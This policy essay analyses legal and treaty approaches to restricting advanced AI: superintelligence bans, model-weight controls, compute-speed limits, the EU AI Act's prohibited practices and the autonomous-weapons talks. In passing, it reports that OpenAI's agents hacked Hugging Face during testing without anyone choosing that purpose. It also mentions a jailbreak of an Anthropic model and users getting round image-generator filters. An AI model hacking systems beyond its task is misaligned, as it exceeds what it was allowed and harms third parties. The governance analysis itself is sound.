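The objection that "superintelligence" is too vague is strongest for criminal law, because people should be able to tell beforehand what could send them to prison. Vagueness would harm a treaty differently, because no court could impose one definition on the United States and China. Each would be tempted to read the word broadly when inspecting its rival and narrowly when defending its own companies.

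A treaty can answer the objection by stating its aim in general terms and putting the measurable limits in annexes. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommends that domestic rules on frontier AI largely leave thresholds and evaluation metrics to a competent authority instead of fixing them in an act of Parliament.

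Such limits could change quickly under the model treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the treaty's agency could immediately lower the training limit for 30 days. Keeping the new limit after that would require the approval of a 15-member council, which would vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum and a simple majority decides, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. This process is fast enough to keep up with algorithmic progress, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting six other governments decide what their companies may train.

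Annexes resolve the objection that a ban on superintelligence is too vague only if they contain numerical limits from the day the treaty takes effect. If governments agreed on the aim but postponed the numbers, inspectors could identify almost nothing that the treaty banned. The Chemical Weapons Convention could cover the poison used on Navalny, which was not on its lists, because chemists could identify it and knew what nerve agents do to people. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar AI system below every limit in the annexes would have no comparable way to show that it was a superintelligence.

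The wording of the aim would still matter, because the agency would need it to judge whether its limits were in the right place. Comparing systems with humans would be a poor guide, since a system could outperform people at most tasks and still be easy to control. The agency would do better to ask whether models just below the limit could help create a system that no government could stop.

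## Banning the possession, release or running of a finished model

A model trained in secret or just below a treaty's limits could still turn out to be dangerous. Once training is over, a treaty can only restrict what people do with the model. It could ban possessing the weights, passing them on or publishing them, deploying the model, or running it above a set scale.

Possessing, releasing, deploying and running a model leave very different evidence. A copy of DeepSeek-R1 on an encrypted portable drive uses no electricity and looks like any other 670 gigabytes of data, so police would find it only if they already knew whom to search. Publishing weights is easy to prove, but it can't be undone. Deployment involves customers or staff who can testify, and a government can also require approval first, as the Sanders-Casar bill would. Running a model on a large scale takes chips that inspectors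 can count and power they can measure.

ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to deploy or operate a superintelligence, but its main offences don't include keeping one. Someone who downloaded the weights and left them on a drive would probably be within the law unless doing so helped somebody develop a superintelligence. A treaty should ban possession too, since the owner could start running the model at any time.

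### Identifying a file that anyone can change

Computers can identify a file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's entire contents. If someone slightly changed one of R1's 671 billion weights, the model would give almost the same answers, but its fingerprint would be completely different. A list of banned fingerprints would therefore identify only unaltered copies.

People also change models for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning them for a particular job or compressing them by storing each weight in fewer bits, which usually lowers their quality somewhat. At four bits per weight instead of eight, R1 shrinks to about 335 gigabytes and fits in the memory of five H100s rather than nine. An inspector with the original could usually recognise both kinds of copy by comparing weights, because light fine-tuning barely changes most of them. That doesn't work for a distilled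 model, which has weights of its own, so the evidence would have to come from its training records.

Section 17 of ControlAI's draft uses the word "derivative" to cover altered versions of a model. After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, the court's order to confiscate and destroy covers the weights, their copies and every derivative, as well as the datasets, source code, research records and hardware relevant to the offence.

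The section doesn't define a derivative. Suppose the convicted company's model had written a million customer-service replies, and a bank had trained a small chatbot on them. The chatbot might count as a derivative even if it could only explain overdraft fees. A British court would probably let the bank keep it, because section 17 covers only items relevant to the offence. A treaty that banned derivatives outright would need its own limit. It could cover only derivatives that kept the capability that made the original illegal, but inspectors would then have to test for that capability, which is difficult.

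Section 17 applies only to items that come from the development or use of a superintelligence, so a company convicted of recklessness before any superintelligence existed could argue that the section doesn't cover its model. But the section mentions partially trained models, which suggests that the drafters wanted to cover unfinished work.

### The American control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain advanced AI models. It applied to models whose developers keep the weights private, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, which the department could adjust.

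The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) covers altered copies more precisely than section 17 does. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad with American-controlled chips, and it still applied after fine-tuning, compression "or other techniques". This wording clearly covers a modified model, but perhaps not a new model distilled from the old one's answers.

The rule also set security conditions for approved data centres abroad. If a connection was fast enough for the weights to leak through it within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow interface, such as one for asking the model questions. For a file the size of R1, this applies to any connection faster than about 42 kilobytes, or some 14 pages of text, per second.

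None of this applied to a company that deliberately published its weights, so a developer could need a licence to send the file to one foreign customer but not to post it for the whole world. American export law has long exempted published software, partly to protect free speech, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. A treaty meant to contain dangerous models would have to do the opposite and restrict publication most tightly. That would limit academic research, because researchers can't examine the inside of a model without its weights.

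The rule had little chance to work, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that this announcement was itself a rule that the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The original rule had never been formally repealed, and the law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters that it was still legally in effect.

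### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any country or any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

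Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared to be reacting to a jailbreak. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the jailbreak was used to find a few minor software flaws that were already known and that, according to Anthropic, other public models could also find.

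Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern.

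Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had regularly sent similar letters to chip companies about particular customers, but none had been nearly as broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The order restricted the models themselves and treated access to them as an export. This is legally doubtful, because someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the weights. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, which held that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it.

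The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the government could reply by pointing to distillation. A foreign laboratory that collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them, so access may eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. The essay rejects this argument because the rules don't treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work back from one to its source code.

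One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department then withdrew the controls on both models and that access began returning on 1 July.

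The order shows that a government can take a model away from users worldwide within hours if one company holds the weights. The same letter to DeepSeek about R1 would have achieved almost nothing, because R1's weights were already public. Since the order named two products, nobody had to count FLOP or run a test to know which models it covered. But it didn't cover competing models, so it gave little protection if any of them had the same capability. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether other models, including published ones, did.

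A treaty body might want similar emergency powers over named models, but governments probably wouldn't grant them without published criteria. The four members of Congress had to ask what standard the department had applied. The department also hadn't consulted other agencies, and the official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that it didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

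### Limits on the speed of computation

A treaty could limit the hardware that runs models instead of identifying the models themselves. A limit in FLOP/s applies to a cluster's speed, so it covers the cluster whether it is training a model or answering questions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's proposal both include such limits.

Dividing a limit by the speed of one chip converts it into a number of chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the ban in *A Narrow Path* works out at 10^19 / 10^15 = 10,000 H100s. Using the faster 8-bit speed would halve every chip count in the table.

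| Proposal | Licence needed above (FLOP/s) | In H100s | Ban above (FLOP/s) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 | 100 | 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10^20 | 100,000 |

A cluster at Miotti's speed limit would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP, the level above which he would ban training runs. Few companies would wait that long for one model, so the speed limit restricts training more tightly than the ban does.

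The same limits allow a lot of inference. R1 needs about 7.4×10^10 FLOP per token. Chips that run models spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so this estimate assumes they reach a tenth of their peak speed. A cluster of 100 H100s would then generate about 135,000 tokens per second, enough for 2,700 agents generating 50 tokens per second each. If the thousand or so agents in the Hugging Face incident had run on a model of R1's size, they would have fitted on a cluster too small to need a licence under either proposal.

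Speed limits are also easier to evade when running a model than when training one. Chips that train a model together need very fast connections, but separate copies of a finished model can run in different buildings and exchange short messages over the internet. An operator could stay below the licensing threshold by putting 90 H100s in each of 20 buildings. To prevent this, a treaty would have to apply the threshold to the combined total of chips that run a model for the same operator, and inspectors would again need to know which model was on each chip.

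Large clusters may escape notice too. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, so a determined government might be able to conceal a cluster around the limit of either ban.

### Models that exist before the ban

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, although its limit on post-training would restrict how much developers could improve them. Barnett supports leaving existing models in use because he thinks they are not catastrophically dangerous and that governments will find a halt easier to sustain if people keep the tools they already rely on.

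Exempting existing models concedes a lot to the companies that are ahead when the treaty takes effect. A company with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP could go on selling it, while a new competitor couldn't legally train one with more than a hundredth of that compute. Developers would also have a reason to finish their largest runs before the deadline, and any harm that existing models can do would remain possible. But a ban on existing models would take useful products away from hundreds of millions of people and couldn't retrieve the weights that companies have already published. If existing models are safe enough, leaving them in use is the better choice.

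That condition is hard to meet because Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly. The definition covers a model that could cause a catastrophe directly, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. METR estimates that AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic, so it is doubtful that all the models of December 2026 meet the condition.

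If somebody trains a model that is dangerous in this sense and then deletes it, a rival government would still have to assume that a copy had survived. Inspectors who watch a plant destroy a tank of sarin can know that the contents are gone, but training normally puts copies of a model's weights on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. The developer could also take a copy more easily than any thief could.

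A surviving copy does nothing until somebody runs it, so inspectors would have to watch every cluster able to run it. A model of R1's size needs only nine H100s, or five if compressed. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored, so that exemption would have to shrink drastically. Barnett thinks containment might be prohibitively difficult and that never training such a model would cost far less. If the weights became public, he thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop people running them.

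Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. File fingerprints would be useful for the second method because an altered model would not match the approved list. But a hospital that fine-tuned an approved model on its own records would need a new approval before using the result.

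## Banning uses: the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices

An inspector can verify that chips run only approved models without learning what the models are used for. A hospital could use an approved model to read scans, and a police force could use the same model to pick protesters out of a crowd. A use ban targets the purpose. The fullest list of such bans in force is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits ten practices. It is separate from the compute threshold in Article 51.

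Eight of the ten bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. EU legislators added the other two, on sexual material, through a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Those two have applied since 2 December 2026, as set out in the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The table summarises the amended article as consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

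| Prohibited practice | Main limit or exception | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely | February 2025 |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely | February 2025 |
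| Making realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person | The person's explicit consent | December 2026 |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Narrow legal defences, such as criminal investigation | December 2026 |
| Social scoring, or rating people on behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result | Only if the treatment is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original context | February 2025 |
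| Predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Support for human assessments based on objective facts | February 2025 |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None listed | February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons | February 2025 |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets; some police work | February 2025 |
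| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Three purposes, with prior authorisation | February 2025 |

A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two. A "nudification" website, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, would risk at most €140,000 if its turnover was €2 million.

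Nine of the ten bans cover supplying a system as well as using it, so authorities can act against a seller before any customer has done harm. The tenth, on live biometric identification, covers only use.

### Manipulation needs a technique, a distortion and a harm

To prove a breach of the first ban, an authority must show three things. First, the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Second, the aim or effect is to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

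All three elements are present if a chatbot pretends to be a bank's fraud department and persuades a pensioner to move €80,000 to a "safe" account. If an online shop's chatbot falsely claims that a €10 mug is the last in stock, it has deceived the customer into buying, but losing €10 is unlikely to count as significant harm. If an honest chatbot recommends a bad investment and the pensioner loses the €80,000, the harm is significant but the chatbot used no forbidden technique.

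The distortion is probably the hardest element to prove, because an authority has to show what people would have done without the manipulation. A company's own experiments could provide this evidence. If 2% of customers buy an insurance policy after an honest sales pitch and 9% of similar customers buy it after a manipulative one, the manipulation probably caused about seven in nine of the second group's purchases, although nobody could tell which ones.

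The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how officials interpret the original bans. Under the guidelines, employers may not use AI to track their staff's emotions and websites may not use it to trick people into spending money, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. The second example presumably covers only serious losses. The emotion ban applies only at work and in education, so a company might still be allowed to use such software on its customers.

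The guidelines are not legally binding, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually. heise online's *AI Act in practice* describes companies and public authorities struggling to tell prohibited systems from "high-risk" ones, which the act allows under strict conditions.

### Live face recognition by police

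The ban on live biometric identification covers systems that identify people at a distance without a significant delay, for instance by comparing their faces with a database. It applies only to law enforcement in places open to the public. The ban doesn't cover police searches of last week's recordings, but police can't avoid it by delaying the comparison for a minute, because the act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays.

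Police may use such a system when it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

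Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it. Suppose a child disappears near a railway station in a country with such a law. Before using the cameras, the police have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start at once and register later, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they have to stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may use the cameras only to confirm the identity of the missing child, so they can't keep a record of who else came through the station.

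This procedure lets a court check the purpose of each use, because the police have to justify the use, including its duration, location and the people it targets. It works only if the judge is free to refuse. A treaty could require the same paperwork, but a government that wanted to use an exception might be approving its own request, and foreign inspectors might see only the requests it chose to show them.

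### Adding fake nudes to the list

Article 5 lists the forbidden purposes rather than the permitted ones, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, so it does not ban a harmful new use until legislators add that use to the list.

That happened with fake nudes. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made huge numbers of sexual images of real people, including children (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Spain proposed a new ban, and other governments had commented by early March, according to a document from the Council of the EU (2026). Legislators adopted the amendment on 8 July and gave companies until 2 December to comply.

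Eleven months is quick for legislation, and less than half the time states took to list the Novichok agents after the Salisbury attack. But those agents were already illegal as weapons before they were listed, whereas Article 5 did not ban fake nudes until December, though other laws may have applied.

The new bans also cover more than a system's intended purpose. A company may not supply a system intended to make the forbidden material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material without significant technical modification. If a company sells an image generator for designing gardens, and a plain request for a fake nude works nine times in ten, the company has broken the ban. The same generator is legal if the company installs a filter that reliably blocks such requests and repairs the filter when users get round it. The regulation's preamble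 adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to make images.

A business that uses the generator breaks the ban only if it intends to make the forbidden material, so producing a nude image by accident is not a violation. The act's definition of a user excludes people engaged in personal, non-professional activity, so a teenager who fakes such an image of a classmate might fall outside the act, although criminal law could still apply.

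The preamble excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies from the ban on fake nudes, along with virtual fitting rooms that expose no intimate parts. It also permits changing the background of an existing intimate photograph, but not editing the photograph to expose more of the person without consent.

Models with public weights are harder to deal with. Köver reports that if someone deliberately removes the safeguards from such a model, the result counts as a new system, and that person becomes responsible for it. That seems fair to the original developer, but authorities then have to find whoever made the change.

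The Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover the new bans, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidance on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. By then the oldest bans had applied for 22 months, though authorities could not impose fines for the first six.

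One day after the ban on fake nudes took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). A day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' operators and the authorities had known since July that it was coming.

National authorities supervise most AI systems, an arrangement the Future of Privacy Forum calls highly fragmented. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the new ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Germany has given its regulator more than 40 new posts for AI work, according to Köver.

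The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those built into very large online platforms. That should make it responsible for Grok on X. A national authority that suspects a violation by such a system can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office can also impose daily penalties on a company that ignores its orders. But its resources look thin. When its new powers over frontier models began in August, its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

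Regulators were already investigating AI-generated sexual images before the new ban. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists formal investigations by the Commission, Ireland's data protection authority and two British regulators.

### The exemption for armies and security services

The act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This holds for any type of organisation, so a private contractor that builds a system only for an army is exempt too. But if an intelligence service lent its face recognition system to the police for burglary cases, the act would apply to that use.

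The EU had little choice but to exempt national security, because its founding treaties leave that to the member states. An international treaty with the same exemption would lose much of its value. Governments that fear a rival's AI mostly fear its use by the rival's armed forces and intelligence services, and one country's spies could use AI to manipulate another country's voters without breaking the treaty. A government could also continue a forbidden project by moving it to a military laboratory.

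The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it binds armies and exempts only certain military purposes. An AI treaty could likewise permit named military uses, separately from whatever governments agree in the talks on autonomous weapons. But governments would have to let inspectors into military sites, and inspectors may find it much harder to work out what an AI model is for than to tell a gas mask from a gas shell.

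### Should law regulate uses or development?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, argued in 2024 that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. He opposed the California bill SB 1047 and compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a law holding the motor's manufacturer liable for the bomb would make it very hard to manufacture motors.

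Article 5 shows the advantages of banning uses. It forbids software that reads emotions at work but allows it for medical reasons, a distinction that a limit on training compute couldn't make. Algorithmic progress doesn't weaken the ban, because social scoring is just as illegal with a small, cheap model as with a large one. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

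One objection to use bans is that they come too late if a model can do harm without anyone choosing that use. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, though nobody at OpenAI had chosen that purpose. Article 5 would have been little help, because it doesn't list hacking and the act excludes most testing before release. The enforcement test reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (October 2026) concerned events inside AI laboratories, not one of the prohibited practices. The EU also gives the Commission separate powers over models, which are more relevant to such incidents.

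Use bans also work badly when the misuse is hidden. Nudification sites have to advertise to find customers, yet most of the popular ones were still online after the ban. If a group ran a downloaded model on its own computers to plan a poison attack, the police might not find out until there were casualties. The Geneva Protocol, which banned only the use of chemical weapons, had a similar weakness.

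Ng's argument is right for harms where somebody chooses the purpose, others can find out, and the authorities can stop the practice before the damage becomes catastrophic. Social scoring, emotion tracking at work, police cameras and most fraud fit that description. Banning the underlying technology would be wasteful, since face recognition also unlocks phones. Ng's critics are right about loss of control and about weapons that could kill thousands of people, because a single violation could be a disaster and punishment afterwards would not undo it. Fake nudes fall in between. A person chooses to make each one, but authorities could never watch every user, and EU legislators sensibly made the companies supplying the generators responsible for safeguards.

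## Banning uses: the talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act bans some civilian uses of AI but exempts military ones. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 member states and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

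From 2024 to 2026, an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Its task was to settle the elements of a possible agreement, but not whether that agreement would be binding. The group defined the weapons, but in November 2026 the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a treaty on them.

### Two versions of the definition

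The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". It must be able to identify, select and engage (attack) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A launcher, a distant radar and the software that joins them could therefore count as one system. A system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if it is used to destroy objects rather than to kill.

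The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026 (strictly, in the early hours of 5 September). The UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The definition, in paragraph 25, keeps the three functions. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the definition also refers to systems that can cause death. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing.

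A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch put on record how the group understood the paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The definition classifies a system by what it "is capable of", not by what its designers meant it for. This stops a manufacturer from escaping the definition by calling a drone's automatic mode a backup. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, purpose decides whether a toxic chemical is a weapon.

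### What each word includes

South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force, because "lethal" is part of the group's mandate. Panama replied that the word has no legal basis in international humanitarian law (the rules that govern armed conflict), which also protects people from injury and civilian property from attack. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records both arguments. If "lethal" refers to what a system can do, it excludes very few weapons. A drone that blows up an empty radar station would still be covered, because the same explosive could have killed a crew, but a microwave beam that can only disable small drones would not.

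The word "identify" could exclude more weapons from the definition. An earlier version, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, required only that a system select and engage a target, and delegates argued at length about which functions to include. Each added function narrows the definition, because the system has to perform all of them without a person. Suppose a soldier watching drone video marks twelve vehicles as enemy tanks, and software then decides which ones to hit. A government could argue that this weapon is not autonomous because a person identified the targets. An ordinary landmine arguably falls outside the definition too, because it explodes under any sufficient weight without identifying a target.

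The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses broader wording that leaves out both "lethal" and "identify". In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it describes weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

Delegates also disagreed about the exclusion for targets that people have chosen, which would cover weapons such as fire-and-forget missiles. The draft excluded attacks on a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose every target in the group. Ireland saw a loophole, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon travels or waits. If a commander identifies a column of army trucks at noon and the drones take three hours to find it, the trucks could be carrying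 refugees by then.

In den Bosch's recorded reading narrows the loophole but doesn't close it. An attack still falls outside the definition if a commander chooses a particular formation to attack. If the commander names only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system decides which objects belong to it, the definition still covers the system. The table applies both versions of the definition to hypothetical weapons.

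| Weapon and its use | December 2025 draft | September 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds | Covered | Covered |
| Drones sent against one tank column, at a time the commander has set | Probably covered | Excluded |
| Drone that waits for approval before each strike but has a setting to skip it | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Microwave beam that can only disable small drones | Probably covered | Probably excluded |

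The first two rows could describe the same drones. They fall within the definition because of what they can do, but the September text excludes them when a commander gives a sufficiently specific order.

### Judgement or control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, refers to "control and human judgment". With the words in that order, "human" might describe only the judgement, which would leave room for control by software.

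Requiring human judgement can be quite different from requiring human control. Since 2012, American policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which suggests that somebody can still intervene after launch. Suppose an admiral carefully chooses a patrol area for an armed undersea drone that will be out of radio contact for a week. The admiral has exercised judgement, but nobody can call the drone off if a ferry enters the area.

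Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Inspectors would have no common standard to apply under a treaty on those terms.

### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The December draft prohibits the use of those that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. For the remaining weapons, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. States should also be able to switch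 these weapons off in time, and prevent them from significantly changing their own missions.

The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids armies to use indiscriminate weapons of any kind. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes two further rules. One would ban the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or otherwise aimed at people. The wording closely follows the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines. The ICRC's main reason is that such a weapon might well attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

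The other rule would limit autonomous attacks to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Their military status doesn't depend on how they are being used at the time. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may have gone back to its normal route by the time a weapon reaches it.

The ICRC's rules would prohibit a sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence, but allow a system that shoots down incoming missiles or one that attacks tanks, even though attacking tanks kills their crews. These rules are much more useful to a court than a ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because they specify the kind of target.

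The adopted text contains neither rule. It also omits a paragraph from the December version that covered steps before use. Under that paragraph, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, and could keep only the minimum quantity needed for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript of the 3 September meeting, in den Bosch said he had removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations.

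Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says that certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text. The final version deals mainly with how armies use these weapons, as the Geneva Protocol of 1925 dealt with the use of poison gas.

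### The American and Russian objections

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, as 日本時事新聞 reports. States could revise it as technology changed and follow it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia holds that humanitarian law already applies in full and likewise sees no convincing case for preventive restrictions.

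American resistance extends beyond weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States said the new resolution risked leading towards global governance of the technology.

The American point about updating is fair, but a binding protocol with an easily amended annex would largely address it. The argument that existing law is enough depends partly on whether a machine can reliably tell a surrendering soldier from one reaching for a gun. If it can't, the ICRC's ban on targeting people would restrict a law-abiding army very little, but if it can, the ban might sometimes force an army to use a less precise weapon.

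### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the 128. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN committee to urge the CCW's members to start negotiating. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

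The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Partway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The table compares the main proposals with the outcome, using figures that 日本時事新聞 took from the conference documents.

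| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | New protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

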